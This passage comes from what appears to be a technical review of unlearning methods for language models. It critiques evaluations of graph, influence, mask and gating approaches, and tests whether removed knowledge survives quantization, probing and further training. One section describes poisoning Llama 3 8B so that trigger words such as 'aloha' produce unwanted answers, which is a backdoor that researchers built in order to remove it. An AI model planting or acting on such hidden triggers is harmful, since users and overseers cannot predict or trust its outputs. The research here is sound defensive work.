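Sadhu and colleagues also compare two methods of locating the circuit, and they call the overlap independent validation of the circuit hypothesis. Gradient sensitivity, which measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights, had pointed to layers 14, 15 and 16 in Llama. Edge attribution ranked the MLPs in layers 30, 14, 31, 19 and 29 highest, followed by those in layers 15, 20, 16, 21 and 17. Its top five therefore include one of the three layers found by gradient sensitivity, and its top ten include all three.

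The model has 32 layers, so some overlap could arise by chance. If the top five were a random choice, the probability of including at least one of layers 14 to 16 would be

$$1 - \binom{29}{5}\Big/\binom{32}{5} \approx 0.41$$

Sharing one layer is therefore hardly surprising. The probability that a random top ten would include all three is

$$\frac{10 \times 9 \times 8}{32 \times 31 \times 30} \approx 0.024$$

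This looks much more impressive at 2.4 per cent, but the calculation treats the layers as independent. Adjacent layers often do similar work and get similar scores, so a ranking that includes layer 14 is more likely to include 15 and 16. The top ten layers are 14 to 17, 19 to 21, and 29 to 31. A model with 32 layers has 30 possible blocks of three adjacent layers, and four of those blocks lie entirely within the top ten, so a block chosen at random would match completely about 13 per cent of the time.

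The two methods are also not fully independent, because both use gradients from the same model and could share a bias towards certain layers. Sadhu and colleagues cite the same earlier work on fact storage to support the high ranking of the last layers and, elsewhere, as evidence that facts are stored mostly in the middle layers. Because these expectations are so loose, many different rankings would seem to confirm the theory.

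Boglioni and colleagues object that comparing one attribution method with another measures only whether they agree, because neither provides an independent record of where the knowledge is. A more direct test would apply the same unlearning loss to each block of three adjacent layers in turn and see whether layers 14 to 16 gave the best trade-off.

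## Do graph methods do better than simpler gradient-based unlearning?

Graph methods usually score higher than the baselines in their own papers, but the graph is hardly ever the only difference between the methods compared. Several simpler methods use gradients or influence to guide unlearning without following links between examples. In the closest published test, simple text similarity gave about 70 per cent of the improvement that influence scores did.

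### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, both methods use the same loss, data and amount of computation, and the developer tunes them with equal care, so that only the graph differs. Tuning matters a great deal because gradient ascent collapses easily. Equal access to data matters because a graph can bring in outside information, such as the facts GPT-4.1 extracts for GraphSU. The computation should include building the graph, since a developer could use that time to try more settings for the baseline.

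To test a data graph, a developer would need four runs that differ only in which examples the model has to forget:

- **The request alone.** This is the baseline.
- **The request plus random examples**, at reduced weights. An improvement here means that acting on more text helps, whatever the text is about.
- **The request plus the most similar examples**, at the same reduced weights. An improvement over random examples means that the choice of examples matters.
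- **The request plus examples chosen by diffusion**, again at the same weights. Only an improvement over plain similarity is evidence for the graph, because diffusion can follow a path while plain similarity uses only direct links.

Suppose example A gives Agnes Tull's birthplace, example C gives her translator's birthplace, and no edge joins them directly. Plain similarity would give C no forgetting weight, while diffusion through B would give it a small one, such as 0.035. The last run would show whether such small weights make any difference.

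GraphSU, NEDS, MAGE and CURE each lack at least one of these runs. GraphSU's seed-only control, for instance, keeps the loss fixed but can't show whether diffusion matters. Methods that use a graph of model components need similar controls that choose equally large sets of components at random or by gradient size alone.

### RapidUn: weights from influence

RapidUn comes closest to this standard, because one of its experiments changes only the score that determines the weights. Zhao and colleagues estimate the influence of every example in a small forget set and a small retain set on every other example. They then average each example's links, so no path through the graph plays any part. The basic score of forget example $i$ is

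$$S_i = \text{FF}_i - \text{FR}_i$$

where $\text{FF}_i$ is its average influence on the forget set and $\text{FR}_i$ its average influence on the retain set. RapidUn pushes hardest on examples that strongly affect the unwanted behaviour and barely affect the rest. Retained examples get a matching score. In the main experiments, the formula also subtracts versions of both averages that use only the tokens of the unwanted answers. This partly undoes the first term, and Zhao and colleagues give no reason for it.

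RapidUn turns scores into weights by subtracting the median from each score and dividing by the typical spread, then by a temperature of 0.7. It takes the exponential of the result within fixed limits and rescales the weights to average 1. Three forget examples with scores of −1, 0 and 1 would get weights of 0.29, 0.75 and 1.96. RapidUn then trains with a gradient difference loss that uses these weights, and updates only the LoRA matrices.

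For the main test, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 7,192 ordinary instructions and 799 poisoned ones, in which triggers such as "aloha" led to science-fiction answers. They gave the unlearning methods only about 40 poisoned examples and 120 ordinary ones. Before unlearning, 84.4 per cent of prompts with known triggers produced the unwanted answers. The table shows the results of replacing only the score in the procedure.

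| Score behind the weights | Relative cost of scoring | Unwanted answers, known triggers | Unwanted answers, new variants | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 1.0 | 15.4% | 9.7% | 44.56 |
| Loss of each example | 0.3 | 16.8% | 11.3% | 45.30 |
| Size of gradient | 1.2 | 17.4% | 11.9% | 45.18 |
| Inner product with the forget direction | 1.2 | 17.3% | 12.3% | 45.35 |
| Overlap of text embeddings | 0.2 | 18.5% | 13.8% | 44.43 |
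| Random | 0.2 | 25.8% | 15.3% | 45.90 |

Influence scores removed the most, but their lead is small. On known triggers, they beat random scores by 10.4 points. Text embeddings beat random scores by 7.3 points, with a fifth of the scoring compute and slightly lower perplexity than influence, and the loss alone beat them by 9.0. The 1.4-point gap between loss and influence is about the size of the variation between training seeds, which was one to three points in a separate test of three of the methods.

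Much of RapidUn's lead over earlier work may come from how it applies the scores. LoReUn, which weights forget examples by their loss and treats retained examples equally, left 21.4 per cent of unwanted answers. Using loss in RapidUn's procedure lowered this to 16.8 per cent, a much larger gain than the one from then replacing loss with influence. In another test, RapidUn left 16.3 per cent when it used only influence within the forget set and within the retained set, and 15.3 per cent when it also used influence between the two sets.

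Those links may matter more when the forget set and the retained examples are alike. When Zhao and colleagues switched from retained examples that differed from the forget set to ones that closely resembled it, unwanted answers rose from 23.7 to 33.8 per cent with equal weights, but only from 14.8 to 17.4 per cent with RapidUn. A data graph ought to help most in this case, but the test did not include weights based on loss or text similarity.

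RapidUn also needed fewer forget examples than equal weighting. With 20, it left 19 per cent of unwanted answers, as many as equal weighting left with 80. Its advantage nearly vanished when the task was to remove knowledge instead of a trigger. On TOFU's 5 per cent task, it scored 0.53 for forget quality and 0.52 for utility, compared with 0.52 and 0.51 for BalDRO-DV, which emphasises hard examples and uses no influence estimates.

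On a larger set of instructions, RapidUn was 77 times as fast as retraining, taking 0.13 hours instead of 10.01. But it lowered the rate of unwanted answers by 29 points, compared with 96.7 for retraining. Gradient difference with equal weights took 0.09 hours and lowered the rate by 9 points, so RapidUn achieved a reduction 20 points larger with two or three more minutes of computation.

### GUARD: one inner product for each forget example

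A developer can measure an example's average link to the retain set without calculating any individual link. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, score forget example $i$ by

$$a_i = \bar g_R \cdot g_i$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient and $\bar g_R$ is the average gradient of the retain set. The average of many inner products equals one inner product with the average, so removing 10 per cent of TOFU takes 400 inner products instead of 1.44 million. The weights are

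$$\omega_i = n_F\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-a_j/\tau}}$$

where $n_F$ is the size of the forget set and $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. For two examples with scores of 1 and 0, the weights are 0.54 and 1.46 with $\tau = 1$, and 0.95 and 1.05 with $\tau = 10$.

These weights reduce damage because an ascent step of size $\eta$ raises the average loss on the retain set by about $\eta$ times the weighted mean of the scores. With equal weights, that is $\eta\,\bar a$. If the scores are much smaller than $\tau$, GUARD's weights lower it to about

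$$\eta\left(\bar a - \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores. The benefit therefore depends on how much the forget examples differ in their effect on retained data. If all of them had the same score, the weights would be equal and nothing would change.

The theory assumes that the average gradients of the forget and retain sets have a positive inner product. But Ma and colleagues define the starting model as having the lowest possible loss on all the data. At such a minimum the gradients add up to zero, so the two averages point in opposite directions and their inner product can't be positive. Real training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so the assumption may hold in practice. Where it fails, the weights still lower the loss on retained data, but to a first approximation, gradient ascent would not have raised that loss anyway.

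Ma and colleagues report that GUARD forgot about as much as gradient ascent on TOFU while reducing the loss of utility on the retain set, measured by the truth ratio, by up to 194.92 per cent. A loss cannot shrink by more than 100 per cent, so either the score on retained data improved or the percentage was calculated with an unusual denominator. Gradient ascent is also a weak baseline because it has no term for preserving performance on retained data.

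GUARD gives less weight to forgetting the examples that most resemble retained data. If the gradient for Tull's birthplace overlaps heavily with those for other novelists' birthplaces, GUARD will give it less weight than an unusual detail in the same request. Average forgetting could therefore look good even if some examples in the request stayed in the model.

### Can a developer skip examples with little influence?

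Some examples in the forget set may have had almost no effect on the model. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) rank all training examples by estimated influence, drop the lowest-ranked ones from the forget and retain sets, and run an ordinary unlearning method on the rest.

They tested this with the three best entries from a 2023 unlearning competition, which used image classifiers. Dropping low-influence examples from both sets cut running time by up to about half, with little change in accuracy. They also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether the model trained on a given example. Against the top-ranked method, the attack was right 50.9 per cent of the time with the full forget set and 50.7 per cent after they dropped examples in the lowest 60 per cent for influence. Chance is 50 per cent, so the attack barely worked either time.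 On a dataset with fewer images per class, they could drop fewer examples before performance suffered.

There is less evidence for language. Kleiman and colleagues trained a small BERT-based model to find the sentence that answers a question, then retrained it without its 8,000 least influential examples. The retrained model did almost as well on those examples as the original. They did not run any unlearning method on a language model.

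Their result makes sense if the goal is to match a retrained model, which could still infer Tull's birthplace from B and C. But if Tull wants her birthplace to be unrecoverable, the result is a poor reason to skip A.

Duplicates are a problem under either goal. A developer who ranked two copies of a fact separately could skip both, even though a model retrained without both copies would not know the fact. A data graph could help here, even with a very simple rule that groups strongly linked forget examples and estimates their influence together.

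### Choosing weights with a gradient mask

The simplest alternative to a circuit is a mask that lets only some weights change. An early influential version came from Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, who score weight $k$ by

$$\theta_k\,g_{F,k} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,g_{R,k}\,g_{F,k}$$

where $\theta_k$ is the weight's value, $g_{F,k}$ and $g_{R,k}$ are its gradients on the forget and retain losses, and $\gamma$ is a setting. They update the weights whose scores are largest in size, whatever their sign. Added up over all weights, the products $g_{R,k}\,g_{F,k}$ give the inner product of the two gradients. WAGLE therefore uses each weight's share of a single edge between the whole forget set and the whole retain set, with no links between individual examples.

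Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, propose a different score:

$$\frac{|g_{F,k}|}{|g_{R,k}| + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. This score, GRI, is higher for weights that matter for forgetting but hardly matter for the retained data. The full method, GRIN, also adds random noise to the selected weights before unlearning.

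They compared several masks on the computer-security questions of WMDP, using NPO every time, and measured retained knowledge with MMLU.

| Weights changed | Accuracy on WMDP-Cyber (lower is better) | Accuracy on MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 45.0% | 58.5% |
| All | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Largest forget gradients | 27.4% | 56.5% |
| WAGLE mask | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| GRI mask | 28.0% | 57.0% |
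| Random mask | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| All, with noise | 27.5% | 57.4% |
| WAGLE mask, with noise | 29.0% | 56.8% |
| GRIN | 26.0% | 57.7% |

Without noise, the gradient and WAGLE masks caused 0.8 points more forgetting than a full update, but also lowered MMLU by 0.6 to 0.9 points more. A slightly stronger full update might have had the same effect. Guessing gives 25 per cent on WMDP, so a method that reaches 28 per cent has little room to lower the score further. Even with 2,000 questions, a score near 28 per cent would have a standard error of about one point.

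The random mask forgot clearly less, but it also kept more of the model's other knowledge, so it may just have been a weaker edit. A fair comparison would require strengthening it until it forgot as much as the others, then comparing MMLU scores. In their 2025 localisation study, Lee and colleagues compared the full trade-off between forgetting and retention and found no clear advantage for localisation over random selection.

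WAGLE and GRI scored within a point of each other, which is more surprising because they seem to treat the retained data in nearly opposite ways. Jia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to one millionth for WMDP, which makes the second term of their score very large. They ignore its sign, so their mask should favour weights with large gradients on both the forget and retain sets, while GRI avoids weights with large retain gradients. This contrast may not hold if Anjarlekar and Pombra ran WAGLE with a very different setting.

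GRIN had the best combination of scores, but a full update with noise came within 1.5 points of it on WMDP and 0.3 on MMLU. With the WAGLE mask, noise reduced forgetting. Masking also requires choosing what share of the weights to change, which a full update does not. Anjarlekar and Pombra tried four values for this share on TOFU.

On TOFU, where the unlearning loss trained the model to refuse, the GRI and WAGLE masks preserved retained answers better than a full update did. Word overlap with the correct retained answers was 0.956 with GRI, 0.942 with WAGLE, 0.908 with a full update and 0.903 with a random mask. On general facts, the full update scored 0.900, while GRI and the random mask both scored 0.870.

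How well a mask seems to work also depends heavily on the full update it is compared with. In WAGLE's experiment on WMDP, accuracy on MMLU fell to 37.5 per cent when NPO was applied to all weights, but was 50.3 per cent with the mask. In Anjarlekar and Pombra's run, the model kept 57.1 per cent after a full update that removed slightly more knowledge of computer security. WAGLE also tested biology, so its task may have been harder. Even so, the mask's advantage of 13 points in the first paper became a disadvantage of 0.9 points in the second. CLUE's lead over full updates could be equally sensitive to the baseline.

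### Causal Routing: gates on a frozen model

Causal Routing for Unlearning (CRU), which appeared in September 2026, uses neither an influence graph nor a circuit and leaves the model's weights alone. Prenkaj and colleagues look at the outputs of the last four blocks of the model and select the neurons whose values vary most from one forget example to another. They then add a small network to each of these blocks. It produces a gate between 0 and 1 for every selected neuron at every token and multiplies the neuron's value by it. Training minimises

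$$\bar w_F + \lambda\,(\bar w_R - 1)^2$$

where $\bar w_F$ and $\bar w_R$ are the average gates on forget and retained text. If the small networks could not tell the two kinds of text apart, both averages would settle at $1 - 1/(2\lambda)$, or 0.5 with $\lambda = 1$. On TOFU's 10 per cent task the gates averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on forget text and 0.79 to 0.85 on retained text, so they did respond to the input.

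On RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, CRU had the lowest recall of the targets. With adversarial prompts, the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 0.052 on average, compared with 0.250 for the strongest baseline. A separate TOFU test supports the choice of neurons, because the model forgot almost nothing when the researchers gated random neurons in the same layers. A gate can only weaken the signals that pass through it, so it can't compensate for a poor choice of location the way an ordinary weight update can.

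Prenkaj and colleagues tested the baselines under less favourable conditions than CRU. They ran the baselines at default settings but searched over several settings for CRU on RWKU. On TOFU's 10 per cent task, their NPO run reduced a Llama model's utility to zero, whereas Zhang and colleagues had kept most of a model's utility on the same task by using NPO with a retain term.

Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is gone and not merely harder to reach, but the base model must still contain it because its weights are unchanged. As they note in the appendix, deleting the added networks restores the original model, so anyone who holds the weights can undo the unlearning at once, without any training. The low recall is still good evidence that ordinary users and some adversarial ones would struggle to extract the knowledge.

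Even with the gates in place, the knowledge may remain in the model. The gates act only on the last four blocks, so everything the earlier blocks compute about the target remains until the signal reaches the first gate. The researchers also report a slightly higher vulnerability to membership inference, which is hard to reconcile with complete removal. CRU is better described as a learned filter inside the model. A filter may be enough for a company that hosts a model and controls access to it, but it would not protect a model that others can download.

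CRU's memory advantage depends on what it is compared with. On TOFU with the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, it needed 14.2 GiB and the baselines needed 71.2 GiB. On RWKU, where the researchers measured the recall, the baselines needed 42.7 GiB. CRU's figure is almost exactly the size of the model's weights at four bytes each. The baselines needed about five times that on TOFU and three times on RWKU because they also store gradients and other values used in training for every weight. LoRA also avoids most of this extra storage, so a baseline with LoRA would have been a better test.

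### What each step costs

The published costs come from different models and hardware, so they show only the rough scale of each step.

| Step | Reported cost | What a developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | GraphSU has GPT-4.1 read every example, and its timings leave this out | The facts, for any model trained on the same data |
| Gradients | RASLIK stores 0.25 MB per example for a 7-billion-parameter model | Little after the weights change |
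| Searching for edges | GraphSU: 7.5 minutes to build a graph of 4,000 examples; RASLIK: 42 seconds for one query over 52,000 | Edges based on text, but not those based on gradients |
| Finding components | CRU: half a minute per target; edge attribution on Llama 3.1 8B: 20 minutes | The map, for as long as the model's circuits stay the same |
| Updating the model | GraphSU: 6 minutes per request; CRU: 24 minutes per target on RWKU | Nothing, since each request needs its own update |
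| Checking for leakage | GraphSU: over an hour | The test questions, if the same target comes up again |

Simple masks add little to the time unlearning takes. Anjarlekar and Pombra spent about 7 per cent as much time making their mask as running the unlearning. CRU saves time by finding neurons without gradients, but its total time on TOFU was 9.7 minutes, about three times that of the preference-based methods.

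Reusing a graph spreads its construction time over more requests. If GraphSU handled 100 requests with one graph, construction would average only 4.5 seconds per request, so at this scale construction time is not a serious objection to using a graph.

Building the graph could become slow with more data. Going from 4,000 to 52,000 examples multiplies the number of pairs by 169, and if construction time grew in proportion, the graph would take about 21 hours to build. A developer could avoid this by searching only around each request, as RASLIK does, but would then have less to reuse for later requests.

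Gradient edges and circuits go out of date as the model changes, so the developer also has to decide how often to recalculate them. None of these papers measures how quickly the results get worse. CRU doesn't change the base model, but each request needs its own gates, and Prenkaj and colleagues leave handling several requests to future work.

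## Does the knowledge stay removed, and what new risks does the graph bring?

Once a model stops giving Agnes Tull's birthplace, the developer still has to find out how thoroughly the fact is gone. There are three separate things to test:

- **Answers.** The model no longer states the fact, even when someone rewords the question or asks about related facts.
- **Internal state.** Nobody can read the fact from the signals inside the model, such as the activations of a hidden layer.
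- **Durability.** The fact does not come back when someone compresses the model or trains it further.

A gate added to frozen weights can block an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. Testing whether removal lasts also requires a comparison, because any model can learn a person's birthplace from text that states it. A fair test trains the model on related text that leaves the fact out, or measures whether the model relearns the fact faster than one that never knew it.

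How thoroughly a developer needs to remove knowledge depends on the request. Shankar and colleagues argue that changing the model's answers is usually enough to stop it reproducing copyrighted text. They think removing memorised personal details also calls for weakening their traces inside the model, and that removing hazardous knowledge calls for a model equivalent to one retrained without it.

Most studies of graph methods have tested only the model's answers. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their leakage score for GraphSU measures what a fixed family of questions can recover, not whether the model's internal representations still contain the fact. The main results for MAGE, Concept Unlearning, NEDS and CURE also concern answers or predictions. Shah and colleagues infer from answers that one unlearning method hides knowledge and another disrupts it. PrivUn did test further training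 after its gradient-selected unlearning, and about a third of the private details came back. Sadhu and colleagues, who used a circuit graph to choose layers, ran the main test of compression.

### Why small changes can vanish when weights are rounded

Quantization stores each weight with less precision to save memory. The 4-bit format NF4 uses a scale factor to fit 16 levels to the weights, then rounds each weight to the nearest level. Sadhu and colleagues put the smallest gap between levels at about 0.00084 for the MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B.

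Suppose that a weight of 0.00100 lies between levels at 0.00084 and 0.00168. The boundary is halfway, at 0.00126.

| Change from unlearning | Weight before rounding | Weight after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0010000 | 0.00084 |
| 0.0000022 | 0.0010022 | 0.00084 |
| 0.00084 | 0.0018400 | 0.00168 |

Rounding erases the small change but keeps the large one. Sadhu and colleagues argue that ordinary unlearning makes changes of the smaller kind because it spreads them across the whole model. If the loss on retained data may rise by at most $\epsilon$, they limit the size of the change to each weight to

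$$\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{N F}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights changed and $F$ is the average sensitivity of the retained data to those weights. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, $F = 1$ and all 8.03 billion weights, the limit is about 0.0000022.

Concentrating the edit in fewer weights allows larger changes. Sadhu and colleagues estimate that their method, MANSU, effectively changes 3.2 per cent of the weights, which raises the limit by a factor of about 5.6, to 0.000012. That is still about one sixty-seventh of the gap between levels. MANSU therefore applies a floor after training, which enlarges any smaller nonzero change in the chosen layers to the size of the gap and keeps its sign.

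Rounding can erase the change to a single weight, but the argument is too strong when applied to the whole update. A change of only 0.0000022 would carry a weight of 0.001259 across the boundary, and its rounded value would then change by 0.00084. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, about one in 380 will cross, and the rounded value of each will move about 380 times as far as unlearning moved the original weight. The average change therefore survives, although rounding makes it much noisier.

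The formula also conflicts with MANSU's results. With the same value of $F$, applying the floor to 3.2 per cent of the weights would raise the loss on retained data by about 90, which would ruin the model. But the model kept most of its general ability, so the assumed sensitivity was probably far too high for those weights. Other methods may therefore be able to make larger changes than the argument implies.

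### Did MANSU survive compression?

The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after quantization, and on MMLU before quantization only. Random guessing scores 0.25 on both. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't need a copy of the original model. Surgical gradient ascent changes only layers 14 to 16.

| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP before | WMDP after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
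| No unlearning | 0.763 | – | 0.603 |
| Gradient ascent, all layers | 0.260 | 0.310 | 0.235 |
| Surgical gradient ascent | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.483 |
| NPO | 0.443 | 0.423 | 0.563 |
| SimNPO | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.295 |
| MANSU | 0.430 | 0.390 | 0.573 |

Quantization brought back some knowledge after gradient ascent, but only five of the fifty accuracy points the model had lost. If rounding had erased the whole update, accuracy would have returned to near 0.763.

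MANSU had the best balance, although NPO came close on all three measures. Sadhu and colleagues describe NPO as forgetting half as much as MANSU, but before quantization the two methods lowered accuracy by 0.320 and 0.333. On Qwen3 8B, MANSU preserved MMLU performance well but removed much less hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 0.803 to 0.617, and then to 0.581 after quantization, so the model still answered most of them correctly.

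Sadhu and colleagues interpret the further drop after quantization as stronger erasure. But quantization can lower any model's accuracy, and they did not report the original model's score after quantization, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with unlearning.

Removing the floor shrank the drop from 0.040 to 0.008, which suggests the floor matters. With the floor and randomly chosen layers, the drop was 0.024, so a large part of the benefit does not depend on the circuit. The floor also does not guarantee that knowledge stays removed, since accuracy rose by 0.028 after quantization when Sadhu and colleagues applied it to the lowest-ranked layers. One reason may be that NF4's levels are unevenly spaced and the floor matches only the smallest gap. A weight between more widely spaced levels can still return to its old level.

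The run without the floor scored 0.471 on MMLU, ten points lower than the full method. The floor only enlarges changes after training has ended, so it is hard to see how leaving it out could lower the score that much. The two runs may have differed in some other way, which casts doubt on the comparison.

### What remains in the model's internal state?

Sadhu and colleagues also traced the circuit again after unlearning. They added up the changes in its edge scores and divided by the original total, so 0 means an unchanged circuit. MANSU scored 1.143, while LUNAR, which redirects the model's internal signals, scored 0.041. A high score shows that the answer no longer depends on the same edges in the same way, but the fact might still be readable from the activations. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that general damage to the model can also raise the score. SimNPO scored 1.433, and the model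 lost half of its MMLU accuracy.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained linear probes on unlearned models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's activations. The probes could still distinguish texts in the forget set from other texts after all the main unlearning methods the researchers tested, none of which used a graph.

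The probe detects that a question about Tull was part of the deletion request, but it does not read out "Trieste". It might be detecting a mark left by the unlearning, since training a model to treat certain questions differently could make them easier to recognise.

Goel and colleagues therefore used a second measure that counts only the information the unlearned model shares with the original. They trained one probe on the final hidden layer of each model and pushed the two probes to make the same predictions. They call the information recovered this way residual knowledge and measure it in bits. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit.

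| Method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, TOFU | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.002 |

All five methods score far above the usual forget-quality pass mark of 0.05, yet they leave very different amounts of residual knowledge. The figure for the retrained reference is reassuring but a little surprising. The original model learned about both groups of authors in the same way, so its probe must separate them by content, and the retrained model is given the same names. The probes may rely mostly on what the original model had learned about each author.

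Averages can also hide individual failures. For one forgotten author, the estimated probability that a question belonged to the forget set fell from 0.95 in the original model to 0.17 after unlearning, but for another it fell only from 0.92 to 0.85.

Residual knowledge also helps predict whether the removal will last. It correlated with the success of further-training attacks at 0.60 to 0.71 in three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership test. Even the highest of these correlations leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so probing for residual knowledge can't replace testing the model with further training.

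### Why shared representations make forgetting shallow

Further training often restores forgotten knowledge quickly. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) trace this to the overlap between the forget set and ordinary text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 directions in which MLP activations varied most on hazardous biology text also accounted for 36.4 per cent of the variation on harmless text. Some corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", or even to "the". Directions with less variation responded to more specialised content.

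Editing the shared directions harms general ability, and further training on similar text easily reverses the edit because that training changes the same directions. Sondej and colleagues measured how much of each update fell in the top 50 of the main directions they analysed. The share was 34 per cent for further training, 33 to 41 per cent for standard unlearning methods and about 6 per cent for RepSelect.

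RepSelect does this by shrinking the strongest directions before it updates the weights. If a direction is ten times as strong as the weakest one being shrunk, RepSelect cuts that direction's part of the update to a tenth. Specialised directions then make up more of the update.

After further training, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best of five other methods in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. On hazardous biology with Llama, further training raised the probability only from 0.017 to 0.033. But every method had to stop once it had slightly changed the model's predictions on ordinary text, and under that limit NPO and RMU had barely reduced the hazardous knowledge even before further training. The large ratios therefore partly reflect how little the other methods removed. On abusive text about animals, RepSelect's lasting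 reduction was only about 13 per cent per token.

RepSelect uses no graph, but its results show a limit of circuit graphs. A graph whose nodes are layers or attention heads can help a developer find the MLP that supplies Tull's birthplace. It doesn't show which directions inside that MLP the model also uses for other novelists, so an edit to the right MLP could still be shallow.

### Separating knowledge during training

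A developer can prepare for removal before the model learns the knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with selective gradient masking (SGTM). Wybitul and colleagues used this kind of training to steer biology into a reserved part of their Wikipedia models. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model in this way. They then trained the model further on a mixture of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps and 13 million tokens, so SGTM took seven times as long to undo. A model never trained on articles labelled as biology or one of three related subjects also took 350 steps. SGTM's removal was therefore about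 as durable as leaving out the data, which is the most this test could show.

Unlike a graph built after training, SGTM requires the developer to choose the topic, label at least some of the text and reserve part of the model before training starts. Training also takes about 5 or 6 per cent more computation. The labels need not be complete. A bilingual model that was meant to lose its Spanish learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as it would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training.

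Developers can build a graph after a model is trained, for a removal request that nobody foresaw, such as one about Tull's birthplace. But no graph method has evidence of durability comparable to SGTM's. That evidence is also limited, because the models were small and Shilov and colleagues measured loss rather than the models' ability to carry out dangerous tasks.

### When the graph has the wrong edges

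If the graph is missing an edge between a supporting fact and the target, unlearning may leave that fact untouched, and the target can then leak through it. Wei and colleagues measured leaks through related facts, but the claim that missing edges contribute to GraphSU's remaining leakage is an inference.

Khan and colleagues suggest that some of the supporting evidence lies just below the cut-off or is spread over several weak paths. They did not test this by restoring missing links and checking whether the leaks stopped. The developer could search the training data again with a different tool, such as keyword search, and test whether the remaining facts together imply the target.

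A false edge can cause unlearning to delete knowledge that the model should keep. This is also an inference, because Khan and colleagues did not sort the selected neighbours into relevant and irrelevant ones and measure the damage to each group. They did measure word overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers on neighbouring retained examples. After complete deletion on TOFU, the overlap score was 32.8 with GraphSU and 31.8 with the control that used no neighbours. Both scores are poor, but adding neighbours to the deletion request did no extra measurable damage to these examples. GraphSU selects at most 72 neighbours, so a person could read them all and reject those that reveal nothing about the target. The developer could test the rejected examples after unlearning to check that the model still knows them.

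The same errors have different effects in NEDS, the method by Dahal and colleagues that protects neighbours. A false edge could make the model keep a fact that reveals the target, while a missing edge could leave a harmless fact unprotected.

Diffusion can carry an error beyond the two examples that it joins. Take the earlier graph with an edge of 0.8 between A and B and one of 0.2 between B and C, and again start from A with a restart probability of 0.5. Now add a false edge of weight 1 between B and an unrelated example D:

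| Example | Forgetting weight, correct graph | Forgetting weight, with the false edge |
|---|---|---|
| A (the request) | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.035 | 0.0175 |
| D (unrelated) | 0 | 0.0875 |

D has no edge to the request, yet the model now has to forget it five times as strongly as C. The error also halves the weight on C.

Khan and colleagues measured part of this risk by corrupting the extracted facts. Even when they targeted the facts that mattered most to the graph, 66 of the 72 neighbours stayed the same. But they left the text embeddings and gradients intact, so the test provides little evidence about errors in those. Selecting the same neighbours also doesn't guarantee the same unlearned model. A developer could rebuild the graph several times with different extraction tools and small random changes to the edges, then act only on the neighbours that keep reappearing.

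### When the tests share the graph's relations

If a developer uses the same relations to build the graph and to write the test questions, the tests will mainly cover routes that are already in the graph. GraphSU's question templates use the aliases and relations in its extracted facts, and some can also use facts from connected examples.

Khan and colleagues measured this risk, and it is large. Most of GraphSU's advantage over its control disappeared on independently written questions. Researchers can guard against it by having someone who has not seen the graph write the questions, and by finalizing both the questions and the detector before unlearning begins.

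### A stored graph can expose what the model forgot

A data graph may contain the fact that someone asked the developer to remove. GraphSU extracts facts such as (Agnes Tull, born in, Trieste) and keeps them for later requests. If the developer removes the birthplace from the model but keeps the extracted facts, anyone who obtains them can read the birthplace without using the model. Keeping the test questions and their expected answers creates the same problem.

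Building a graph can also bring scattered details together. In MAGE, Li and colleagues collect the model's statements about a target and its neighbours. If the target is a private person, the collected statements could resemble a dossier.

This risk is inferred from what the files contain, since none of these studies tested whether someone could steal or misuse a graph. The simplest safeguard is to delete the readable facts after the final checks. A developer who must repeat those checks later could keep the facts separately, with restricted access and a deletion date. The main graph then needs only arbitrary identifiers and edge weights, although the pattern of links alone may still identify someone.

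Sending the training data to an outside company's model for fact extraction creates another copy to protect. Using a local model keeps the data in-house, but when Khan and colleagues did this, it harmed knowledge that the language model was supposed to keep. Perplexity on neighbouring retained examples reached 11.54, above their limit of 10 for retained data as a whole.
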